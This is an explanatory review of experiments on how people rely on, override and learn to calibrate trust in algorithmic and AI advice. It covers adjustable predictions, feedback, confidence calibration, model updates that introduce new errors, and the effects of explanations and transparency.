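People in these experiments usually had to accept all of a model's predictions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model more readily if they could change its predictions. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% of those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace any 10 of the 20 predictions.

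When people could adjust the model's predictions, the size of the allowed adjustment hardly affected how many chose the model. In an online study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People who chose the model didn't use the full adjustment allowed. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles, for example, moved the predictions by 1.3 on average.

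Being able to adjust the model's figures also reduced the effect of visible errors. Another 818 people made ten predictions with either fixed or adjustable figures from the model, and then learned how large their average error had been. Only those with fixed figures became significantly less satisfied and less confident. When everyone chose a method for ten more predictions, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the figures chose to accept them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

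If every small adjustment counted as an override, the override rate would be very high even among people who followed the model closely. In the first study, people who chose the model and could adjust its estimates by up to 10 percentiles ended up 4.7 percentiles away from it on average. People who could not adjust the model and made their own estimates without seeing its figures ended up 18.7 percentiles away.

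Limiting the size of each change seems to work better than limiting the number of changes. In an online version of the first study, with 1,040 people, one group could replace half of the model's predictions. In that group, 77% chose the model, but the group's final predictions were no more accurate than those of people given the all-or-nothing choice.

### Repeated decisions with feedback

Testing whether people come to accept a good algorithm with experience requires repeated choices. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, asked 143 students in Germany to predict 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. In each round, the students could make their own prediction or use an algorithm's. They knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and they had to answer a test question about it before starting. The price history gave no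 useful clues, so an intuitive guess had a 50% chance of being right. Each correct prediction earned €0.50. After every round, the students saw their earnings next to what they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

The students used the algorithm in 25% of decisions in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 46% in the five after that. Over the last 20 rounds, the rate averaged 51% and didn't rise further. In the last five rounds, 79 students used the algorithm more than they had in the first five, 17 used it less and 47 used it the same amount.

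The students decided whether to use the algorithm before seeing its prediction, so declining to use it was not quite an override. If their own predictions were unrelated to the algorithm's, half would have matched it by chance, and the share of all predictions that went against the algorithm would have fallen from about 37% in the first five rounds to about 24% in the last five.

The students already knew the algorithm's accuracy, so they were probably learning about their own ability. Filiz and colleagues attribute much of the early reluctance to overconfidence, which the feedback gradually corrected. Lucky guesses can delay this correction. Someone who guesses every time has about a one in four chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm over 10 rounds, but only about a 4% chance over 40, so luck can't explain why the students still declined the algorithm in almost half of the final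 decisions. Filiz and colleagues conclude that some people remain reluctant to use the algorithm even after learning that this costs them money.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) examines how people respond to advice after the adviser makes one conspicuous mistake. The 87 participants played the manager of a flood protection organization and made ten forecasts of a river's water level. In each round they made a forecast, saw advice, revised their forecast if they wished, and then learned the true level. Everyone received the same advice, but it was labelled as coming from an algorithm for 42 participants and from a human expert for the other 45. The first piece of advice was so wrong that participants who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens, while the other nine pieces were good.

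Immediately after the mistake, the weight of advice changed by about the same amount for both advisers. Between the second round and the tenth, it rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. An early error may therefore do little to reduce reliance in the long run if good advice follows.

But the evidence for this recovery is weak. The estimates come from only 76 people, and the 0.28 is significant only at the 10% level. Leffrang and colleagues also had no group that received good advice from the start, so some of the rise might have happened even without an early mistake. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave participants a reason to see the first mistake as a fluke.

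### Using the AI only where it helps

*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) studied a task in which people should use an algorithm only some of the time, unlike the share-price experiment, where the best strategy was to use it every time. Students in Sydney watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. Working alone, they were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 53% on hard ones. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and the students knew this. Their best strategy was therefore to ask for its advice for all the hard displays and none of the easy ones.

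In one experiment, 162 students each saw 480 displays and could ask an algorithm for advice, which only meant waiting one second. Students who had practised on both hard and easy displays asked for advice on 40% of the hard ones and 8% of the easy ones. Those who had practised only on easy displays asked on 30% of the hard ones and 8% of the easy ones. So students who had found out how badly they did on hard displays used the algorithm more, but only where it was likely to help.

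A smaller experiment tracked how often 65 students asked for the algorithm's advice over six blocks of 80 displays. After each block, the students saw their own score and the algorithm's. Their requests became more frequent on hard displays and stayed level on easy ones. Some students also received a hint that the best strategy was to use the algorithm on every hard display. They asked for advice on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% for students without the hint, but the difference was not statistically significant.

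The students could also reject the advice after asking for it. On easy displays, they accepted almost all the correct recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. On hard displays, they accepted at least 83% of both kinds on average, presumably because they could rarely tell which were wrong. Even so, they were right on 64% of the hard displays in the smaller experiment, below the 70% they would have got by always following the algorithm. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students may have preferred to practise the task themselves.

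The override rate therefore also depends on the mix of cases. Someone who rejects bad advice on easy cases and follows nearly all advice on hard ones will have a higher override rate in a month with many easy cases, even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each answer, but the figure may be too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. In each trial, the participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right or wrong, and was immediately told whether it was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence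 figure was the only useful clue.

The AI was right in half of the trials. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI, which differed in how their reported confidence related to their accuracy. The table shows the median confidence each version was designed to report.

| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Best rule | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 |
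|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With all four versions, participants came to accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, and their acceptance rate at each confidence level moved closer to the AI's actual accuracy at that level.

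Participants with the standard AI overrode it more often as their judgement improved. In the first ten trials, they accepted 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. In the last ten, they accepted 90% and 18%. Since the AI was right half the time, they overrode it in 40% of trials at first and 46% at the end. Correct overrides rose from 26% to 41% of all trials, while mistaken ones fell from 14% to 5%. These participants began by trusting the AI too much, so moving towards the right level of reliance raised their override rate. Experience also improved reliance among the students with the share-price algorithm, but it lowered their override rate because they had begun by using the algorithm too little.

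Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a mathematical model. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when a probability p is 50%. The model converts the AI's stated confidence into the accuracy that the participant expects:

log-odds(expected accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(stated confidence)

Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Participants started with a *b* of about 0.6, so when the AI was 50% confident, they expected it to be right about 65% of the time. After each trial, the model calculates a prediction error, which is 1 (if the AI was right) or 0 (if it was wrong) minus the expected accuracy, and adds a fraction of this error to *b*. The change in *w* is a fraction of the error multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence, so the same error changes *w* more when the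 stated confidence is further from 50%.

Suppose the overconfident AI claims 90% confidence and is wrong. A participant with *b* and *w* both at 0.6 would have expected an 87% chance that it was right, so the prediction error is −0.87. At the average learning rates for this version, *b* falls to about 0.2 and *w* to about 0.5. The participant would now expect 79% accuracy from another claim of 90%, and 55% from a claim of 50%. By the last trial, participants' average *b* had fallen to −1.9, which means they treated a claim of 50% as only a 13% chance of being right. The model matched participants' decisions in 75% of trials.

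The reversed AI was the hardest to learn. Of its users, 44% failed to get more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other versions. On average, both those who failed and those who succeeded began by assuming that a more confident AI is more likely to be right. Those who failed ended with a *w* close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not that higher confidence meant it was less likely to be right. Those who succeeded ended with a *w* of about −2.2.

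People coped well with overconfidence, which is encouraging because neural networks and language models are often overconfident. But the experiment made learning to do so unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. The AI also made frequent errors, whereas one that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three in 50 cases. Users of such an AI would need far longer to see how confident it tends to be when it is wrong.

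### What short experiments leave out

Participants in *Learning to Trust* typically finished in nine minutes, and the share-price sessions lasted about 45 minutes. Li and Steyvers point out that a single session can't show whether people retain what they have learned, and that learning would probably be harder if the right answer came late or never. Their participants also couldn't check the AI's answers themselves, though people at work often can.

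These tasks also leave out most of the reasons why checking might decline over months. Participants earned money for accuracy and had little else to do. They had no backlog of cases to clear, no colleague who would find their mistakes later, no manager to impress and no professional reputation to protect. Users may gradually stop reading an AI's recommendations because they are nearly always right, but a session of 50 trials with an AI that is wrong half the time would not capture this change. The experiments show that people can learn from quick feedback, but not how much of a falling override rate in a workplace comes from such learning.

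All the experiments except *Learning to Trust* took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of their algorithms were simple statistical formulas or advice that the researchers had prepared. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, which was the most common kind of answer. People who now use language models every day may expect quite different things from a new system, so the figures for first use, such as the 66% who preferred an algorithm to themselves, are the most likely to be out of date. *Learning to Trust* is recent, but its AI was a simulation that gave a one-word answer and a percentage, so it doesn't show how people learn to judge a language model whose answers come with fluent written arguments.

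## Experiments in which the AI improves

A user who still judges an improved AI by its old record, like the Bayesian user described earlier, will keep overriding it for some time. Real users might do better if they notice the improvement, or worse if the new version fails on cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

### Watching an adviser improve

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, asked 452 people online to act as a call-centre manager and forecast the number of calls on a given day. Participants knew that the average was 5,000 and saw six facts about each day, such as the weekday and whether a promotion was running. They made eight practice forecasts, learning the true number after each. In the ninth round, which could earn them a bonus, they made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. The weight of advice measured how far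 they moved towards the adviser's forecast.

Some participants saw the adviser's forecasts throughout the practice rounds, while the others first saw them in the ninth round. In one version, the adviser's error stayed between 4.5% and 6.3%, with no trend. In the other, it fell steadily from 12.0% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth. Some participants believed the adviser was prediction software and others believed it was an industry expert, but the forecasts were the same either way.

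| Mean weight of advice | New to the participant | Familiar, not improving | Familiar, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

People who had watched the software make errors without improving gave its advice just over half the weight that newcomers did. Those who had watched it improve gave it almost as much weight as newcomers, and the gap of 11 points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Improvement did not increase the weight people gave to the human expert's advice, perhaps because people already expect humans to learn.

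Participants relied more on the improving software, although its error averaged 6.3% over the practice rounds, compared with 5.5% for the software that didn't improve. Both had the same error in the eighth round. Neither the average nor the latest forecast alone would have given participants a reason to prefer the improving software. They may have noticed the trend. But the improving software was also more accurate in most of the later rounds, and participants may have remembered those best.

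Either way, their reliance was about right. In a pretest, people working alone had an average error of 5.5%. If their errors are independent of the software's, the best weight for software with an error of 4.5% is roughly 5.5² / (5.5² + 4.5²), or 60%, close to the 63.6% that participants gave it. For software with an error of 5.5%, the same formula gives a weight of 50%. The group that saw no improvement therefore gave the software somewhat too little weight, and the newcomers probably gave it too much.

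The experiment measured reliance only once, after the AI had improved, so it can't show how quickly people respond to an AI that improves while they use it. The effect was also modest compared with the differences between people. The published standard errors imply that individual weights had a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the difference between the two familiar versions of the software is a third of that. Berger and colleagues add that real systems can get temporarily worse as they learn, and that nobody knows how bad an early version can be before users give up on it. In deployed systems, the AI improves while its users gain experience, as with the coding agent for which Anthropic has seen human interventions fall.

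### Telling people that an AI learns

*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) used seven online studies, with 2,500 participants in total, to test whether a description of improvement has the same effect as watching it.

Two of the studies examined what people assume about algorithms. In one, 200 people rated how well humans and algorithms can learn while doing a task. When the task was recommending medical treatment, they rated humans 5.8 on a seven-point scale and algorithms 4.6. In the other, 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that judged personalities correctly 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 compared with 4.6) and thought the psychologist was much better at learning from mistakes (5.8 compared with 4.5).

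The other five studies compared an ordinary algorithm with one that participants believed could learn. Most of them gave participants a record of the second algorithm's rising accuracy, and two called it a "machine learning algorithm".

| Task | Participants in the study | Measure | Ordinary algorithm | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging personality | 400 | Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
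| Judging personality | 300 | Chose it over a psychologist | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| Recommending romantic partners | 400 | Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.0 with a rising record, 5.1 with the name |
| Rating an artwork's quality | 200 | Chose it over their own judgement | 43.6% | 66.7% (name only) |
| Selecting an artwork | 800 | Preference over a curator, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 48 |

An improving track record did not increase trust in a human psychologist, which fits the pattern in the call-centre experiment. In the last study, the results were the same whether or not participants had a chance of receiving the artwork.

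However, the rising records may have contained information about accuracy. In the personality studies, the ordinary algorithm was right 80% of the time, while the learning one was right 60% of the time in its "first 3 months", 70% in its "first 6 months" and 80% in its "first year". If those figures are cumulative and the cases were spread evenly over the year, the learning algorithm was right 90% of the time in the second half, so a careful reader should have preferred it. The study of selecting artworks avoids this problem by giving each year's sales separately, rising from 55% to 65%. In that study, the learning algorithm gained only 7 points on a 100-point scale.

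The artwork-rating study shows that a label can raise acceptance of an algorithm that hasn't improved. Participants could rate a picture themselves or leave it to the algorithm, and could earn a 10-cent bonus if the rating was close to an expert's. They knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. Adding the words "machine learning" to its name increased the share who chose it by 23 percentage points. The choice resembled an override because the alternative was the participant's own judgement, but participants chose before they saw the algorithm's answer. They may have taken "machine learning" to mean advanced technology rather than an ability to learn from mistakes. Reich and colleagues didn't test which words in the name mattered, or whether "artificial intelligence" would have worked as well.

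*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested the effect of labelling an algorithm as "learning" in five studies with 1,167 participants, who had money at stake in financial or healthcare tasks. People used algorithms with the label more than those without it. Above a certain level of accuracy, further improvement also increased use more for labelled algorithms than for unlabelled ones. The label may therefore work partly by making people more responsive to real improvement.

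A label is the same for every recommendation, so it can't help users tell right ones from wrong ones. If it lowers the override rate, it will probably reduce correct overrides as well as mistaken ones. A vendor might lower the override rate by renaming the product, with no change in the AI or its users' skill.

### When a better AI makes new mistakes

An update can raise an AI's average accuracy while introducing errors in cases that the old version got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its advice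 on them.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's experience if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers often can't track what each user trusts, so the paper also defines a score that depends only on the two versions:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

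A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are elderly. The old AI makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. The doctor accepts its advice on elderly patients without checking it, but checks the advice on younger ones and catches every error. The doctor keeps these habits after an update that reduces the errors to 20. The table compares two such updates, one that repeats 20 of the old version's 50 errors and one whose 20 errors are all on elderly patients.

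| Per 1,000 patients | AI errors | Overrides | AI errors that pass | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Update with no new errors | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Update with errors on elderly patients | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.98 |

With the second update, the override rate falls from 5% to zero and the AI makes fewer errors, yet the final decisions get worse. The decisions get worse because all 20 of the new version's new errors are in cases the doctor no longer checks. The compatibility score barely reflects this problem, since the new version is still right on 930 of the 950 cases the old version got right.

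Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of disruption in a 150-round online game. In each round, the player saw an object and an AI's verdict on whether it was defective. The player could accept the verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or do the work without the AI and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

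After 75 rounds, some players received an update that raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. If the update introduced no new errors, their performance improved. If it changed which objects the AI got wrong, they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern. Before the update, a player who knew the original pattern perfectly would earn 320 cents per 100 rounds. If all the new errors fell on objects for which this player had learned to accept the AI's recommendation, continuing to follow the original pattern would earn only 20 cents per 100 rounds.

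Learning and relearning were fairly easy in the game because the AI's errors followed a simple, visible rule and players saw the result of each decision. Doctors would take longer to discover that an AI had become unreliable on elderly patients, especially if they no longer checked those cases. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that updates whose effects users can't see are most dangerous for people who already know a system well and trust it. Long experience with one version could therefore make a user worse at supervising the next.

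Ordinary training doesn't prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 past cases and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The models trained on more data performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Most commercial updates are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in training data. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), they propose penalizing new errors more heavily during training:

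new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

With λ = 1, for example, an error counts twice if the old version got that case right. The experiments showed that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a much larger loss.

### Updates to language models

Language models also lose some right answers when developers update them. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates with smaller overall gains tended to lose more. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of an old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the open model Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler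 monkey. On one set of programming problems, five updates to small open models each lost 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 correct solutions that the older model had produced.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several language models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. They counted a grade as right if it exactly matched a human's. The table shows agreement averaged over two sets of queries.

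| Update | Agreement before | Agreement after | Right grades lost, share of all grades | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 0.52 |

Yu and colleagues describe the losses as shares of the grades that the older model got right, but the losses must be shares of all grades to fit their other figures. The GPT update, for instance, reduced agreement by 21 percentage points, but losing 28% of the older model's right grades would reduce it by at most 16 points. The compatibility scores in the table therefore treat the losses as shares of all grades. The Llama update made the model much better overall, but the updated model got wrong more than a quarter of the grades that the older model got right.

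Someone who had learned when to override GPT-4o mini on this task would have had to start again with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini wasn't necessarily worse in general, since its agreement with the human grades rose under a different set of instructions. Smaller updates can be much less disruptive. The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of all grades.

Sheng and Lu tested several possible signs that users should distrust an answer after an update, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions more often added useful information on harder mathematics and code. No single sign worked best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, which would preserve some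 of the behaviour users had learned to expect.

Neither of these 2026 studies included human users, so they measure how much an update changes a model but not how much it disrupts users' decisions. The disruption could be smaller than in the game. A player can learn that the AI fails on blue squares, but if a language model's errors are unpredictable, its users have no detailed pattern to learn and so lose less when the model changes. They may know only roughly how accurate the model is, in which case a better version mainly leaves them too cautious.

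*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy changed too little after both successes and failures. This would prolong unnecessary overrides after a good update and excessive trust after a bad one. But users may partly start afresh when they know that a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from a website where GPT-4 became available about six months after GPT-3.5. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, users had settled into stable ways of phrasing their requests. When they switched to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary about as much as a typical newcomer's. These users chose to switch, however, whereas a silent update gives users no cue to experiment. The logs also record how users wrote requests, not whether they accepted the answers.

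### When the people improve

Users can also get better at the task itself and so need the AI less. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found this in a series of experiments at Google DeepMind. Paid online raters used their own web searches to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker, which was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, could also show them its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

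In the first wave of experiments, individual raters working without the AI were right 75.1% of the time. By the third wave, the figure had risen to 82.7%, still below the AI's own accuracy.

The researchers wanted to use people mainly for the sentences on which the AI was unsure. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time. In the second wave, unassisted raters were right on 67.3% of these sentences, while raters who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict, were right on 73.3%. The evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

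By the third wave, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the same difficult sentences, and the evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right on 70.0%, significantly less than those working alone. The AI had not become worse, but raters could now lose more accuracy by following it.

If the raters' errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in about 43% of its disagreements with second-wave raters on these sentences, but in only 35% of those with third-wave raters. Better raters should therefore override it in a larger share of disagreements. In a system that sends people only the cases on which the AI is unsure, that share could rise with experience because users become more skilled.

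The comparison between waves doesn't follow the same individuals, however. Jain and colleagues drew on one large pool of raters, many of whom had also practised on other fact-checking projects, so the results don't measure how much any one person learned from these experiments. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. The fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and a more accurate one might help the third-wave raters again.

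## Experiments on explanations

The evidence that the fact-checker quoted was an explanation of a single recommendation, which researchers call a local explanation. For a loan application, a local explanation might be that the applicant has missed payments. A global explanation covers the whole system, for example by listing which facts about applicants the system uses and how much each one counts. Other explanations describe reliability, through overall accuracy figures or confidence scores for individual cases, such as the scores that some clinicians see beside a diagnosis.

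An explanation can make people accept more of an AI's recommendations without improving their decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases with two options, and its users override 10% of its right recommendations (80) and 60% of its wrong ones (120). They are right in 840 cases. Adding an explanation makes them more accepting in general, so they override 5% of the right recommendations (40) and 40% of the wrong ones (80). The override rate falls from 20% to 12%, but the users are still right in 840 cases. To improve their decisions, the explanation would have to prevent more mistaken overrides than correct ones.

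### Acceptance day by day

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) tracked acceptance in a two-week game in which 449 online participants each ran a lemonade stand. Each game day, players saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then chose how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. Demand was 0–2 cups on a rainy day, 3–7 on a cloudy day and 8–10 on a sunny day. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, which was worth 2 cents in real money. Players couldn't keep unsold cups for the next day.

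From the third day, an adviser recommended a number after the player had chosen one. The player could switch to the adviser's number or keep their own, but couldn't pick a third. Keeping their own number was an override unless the two matched. The advice equalled the day's demand until the seventh day, when the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended 10 cups. It rained, and nobody bought lemonade. A player who had accepted the advice lost about 5 coins.

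| Day | What had changed | Players who accepted the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First recommendation | 60% |
| 7 | Four days of perfect advice | 85.5% |
| 8 | One bad failure | 61% |
| 10 | Two more days of accurate advice | 66% |
| 11 | Autopilot became available | 94% |
| 14 | Advice was no longer free | 77% |

One failure undid almost all the gains from four days of perfect advice, a much stronger reaction than the counting model predicts. Under that model, a user who began with an estimated accuracy of 60%, weighted as ten cases, would have raised it to 71% after four successes and lowered it to 67% after the failure. The failure also gave players little reason to prefer their own judgement. With a sunny forecast, most would presumably have made 8 to 10 cups anyway and lost nearly as much. Even a player who made the best use of the forecast could hit the exact demand only about 27% of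 the time, while the adviser had done so on four days out of five.

Ben David and colleagues randomly assigned the players to five groups, which received the same advice in different words. One group read that it came from a human expert and another that it came from an algorithm, with no explanation in either case. The other three groups read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands. One of these also read that the algorithm took account of the player's previous sales and market demand, and another that the algorithm was 90% certain.

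The certainty figure helped most at the start. On the third day, 73% of the players who saw it accepted the advice, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanations. This advantage disappeared after four days of perfect advice, presumably because players could judge the adviser by its results. Acceptance then fell by 41% in relative terms (from about 92% to 54%) among players who got no explanation, 21% among those who saw the certainty figure, and 16% among those who read the list of factors.

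The statement of "90 percent certainty" may have softened players' reaction to a failure because it led them to expect one occasionally. This would fit the airline experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people expected far too much of the model. It's less clear why the list of factors helped. Ben David and colleagues meant it to resemble a local explanation, but its wording was the same every day and didn't show how sales or demand had affected the number. The list may have helped only by making the algorithm sound thorough.

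The differences between the explanations could also be partly due to chance. Each group had about 85 to 105 people, and the p-values for these three results were between 0.029 and 0.050. None would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of explanation. The experiment can't show whether explanations help people accept the right advice, because none of the explanations gave players a way to recognize the bad recommendation on the seventh day.

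On the eleventh day, players gained a "Decide for me" button, which let the adviser set the number of cups without showing it to them. Total acceptance, including decisions made this way, rose from 66% to 94%. The AI was the same as before, and explanations had little to do with the rise. Ben David and colleagues attribute it to people's reluctance to make financial decisions and to the small sums at stake. Players who pressed the button had no recommendation to override. A company that counted these decisions as accepted recommendations would see its override rate fall sharply and might mistake that for a rise in trust.

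On the last day, players said how much they would pay for further advice. Those whose algorithm had come with an explanation offered 1.8 coins on average, while those who had received the same advice without an explanation offered 1.0.

### Showing how the model works

A global explanation can go much further than a sentence about data. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used a model whose entire reasoning fits on six charts. It predicts how many bicycles a hire scheme will rent out in a given hour by adding up separate effects:

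predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of wind speed + …

The other four factors are humidity, weather, time of day and type of day. Each chart shows how one of the six factors raises or lowers the prediction.

The researchers recruited 280 participants online. Each made 20 predictions and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. They knew that average demand was 190 bikes and that the model's average error was 80. About half saw the charts before starting. Some participants could freely change every prediction the model made, while the other 180 first had to choose between using the model and relying on their own judgement.

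Among those 180, the share who chose the model was 63.9% for people who had seen the charts and 60.2% for those who had not. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share from 51.1% to 73.9%, similar to the effect in the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

The charts may still have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point difference in choices runs from about −11 to +18 points. People who had seen the charts also made slightly better predictions, with an average error of 109 bikes compared with 116, though this difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that testing reliably for such a small effect would take about 1,300 people. They also note that participants saw the charts only once and may not have studied them, and that general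 patterns give limited help in judging a particular prediction.

Participants who could freely change the model's predictions had an average error of 100 bikes, so on average their changes probably made the predictions worse. But some people's changes helped, since 67 participants with access to the model's predictions did better than the model, compared with only one participant without access.

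Bohlen and colleagues cite similar results from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose participants weren't necessarily more likely to follow a simple, interpretable model than a complex one whose workings were hidden. We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, adds in a summary of that research that transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

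People may override a model more when they understand it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) describe a field experiment they ran at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. MIT Sloan's summary for general readers, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which employees could easily follow. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that they could not interpret.

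When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the simple one. They also made better decisions with the opaque model, leaving fewer shelves empty and bringing in more revenue, although DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing about equally well. Interviews with 14 people at the company suggested a reason. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees made up an explanation of how it had reached the number, decided they had found a flaw, and overrode the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". With the opaque model, employees had no visible reasoning to examine.

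The two models differed in more than their transparency. The opaque one used 16 weeks of data and took account of promotions and holidays, so employees may have had good reason to prefer it. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues think employees accepted the model because of the combination of its opacity and this endorsement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hiding a model's reasoning would have the same effect on its own.

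### Seeing a flaw without being able to correct it

The employees at Tapestry seem to have found flaws that weren't there, but *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) describes an experiment with an algorithm that had a real flaw. People online saw images of between 942 and 3,084 dots and had 60 seconds to guess the number, too little time to count them. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up the result. But it always chose areas near the edges, and most of the dots were in the middle, so its estimates were much too low.

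Biermann and colleagues randomly assigned 1,263 people to four groups, and each group did 16 rounds. One group saw the three areas marked on the image and read how the algorithm used them. Another learned the true number of dots after each round. The third received both kinds of help, and the fourth received neither. The table converts the published averages, which are differences between logarithms, into ratios. An error of 2.5 times on an image of 2,000 dots means a guess of about 800 or 5,000.

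| Help in addition to the advice | People | Average distance from the algorithm's estimate | Average distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Explanation | 314 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| True number after each round | 312 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Both | 313 | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |

The explanation and the true answers both led people to follow the biased algorithm less, but only the true answers made their guesses more accurate. If the researchers had measured only reliance, the two would have looked equally effective.

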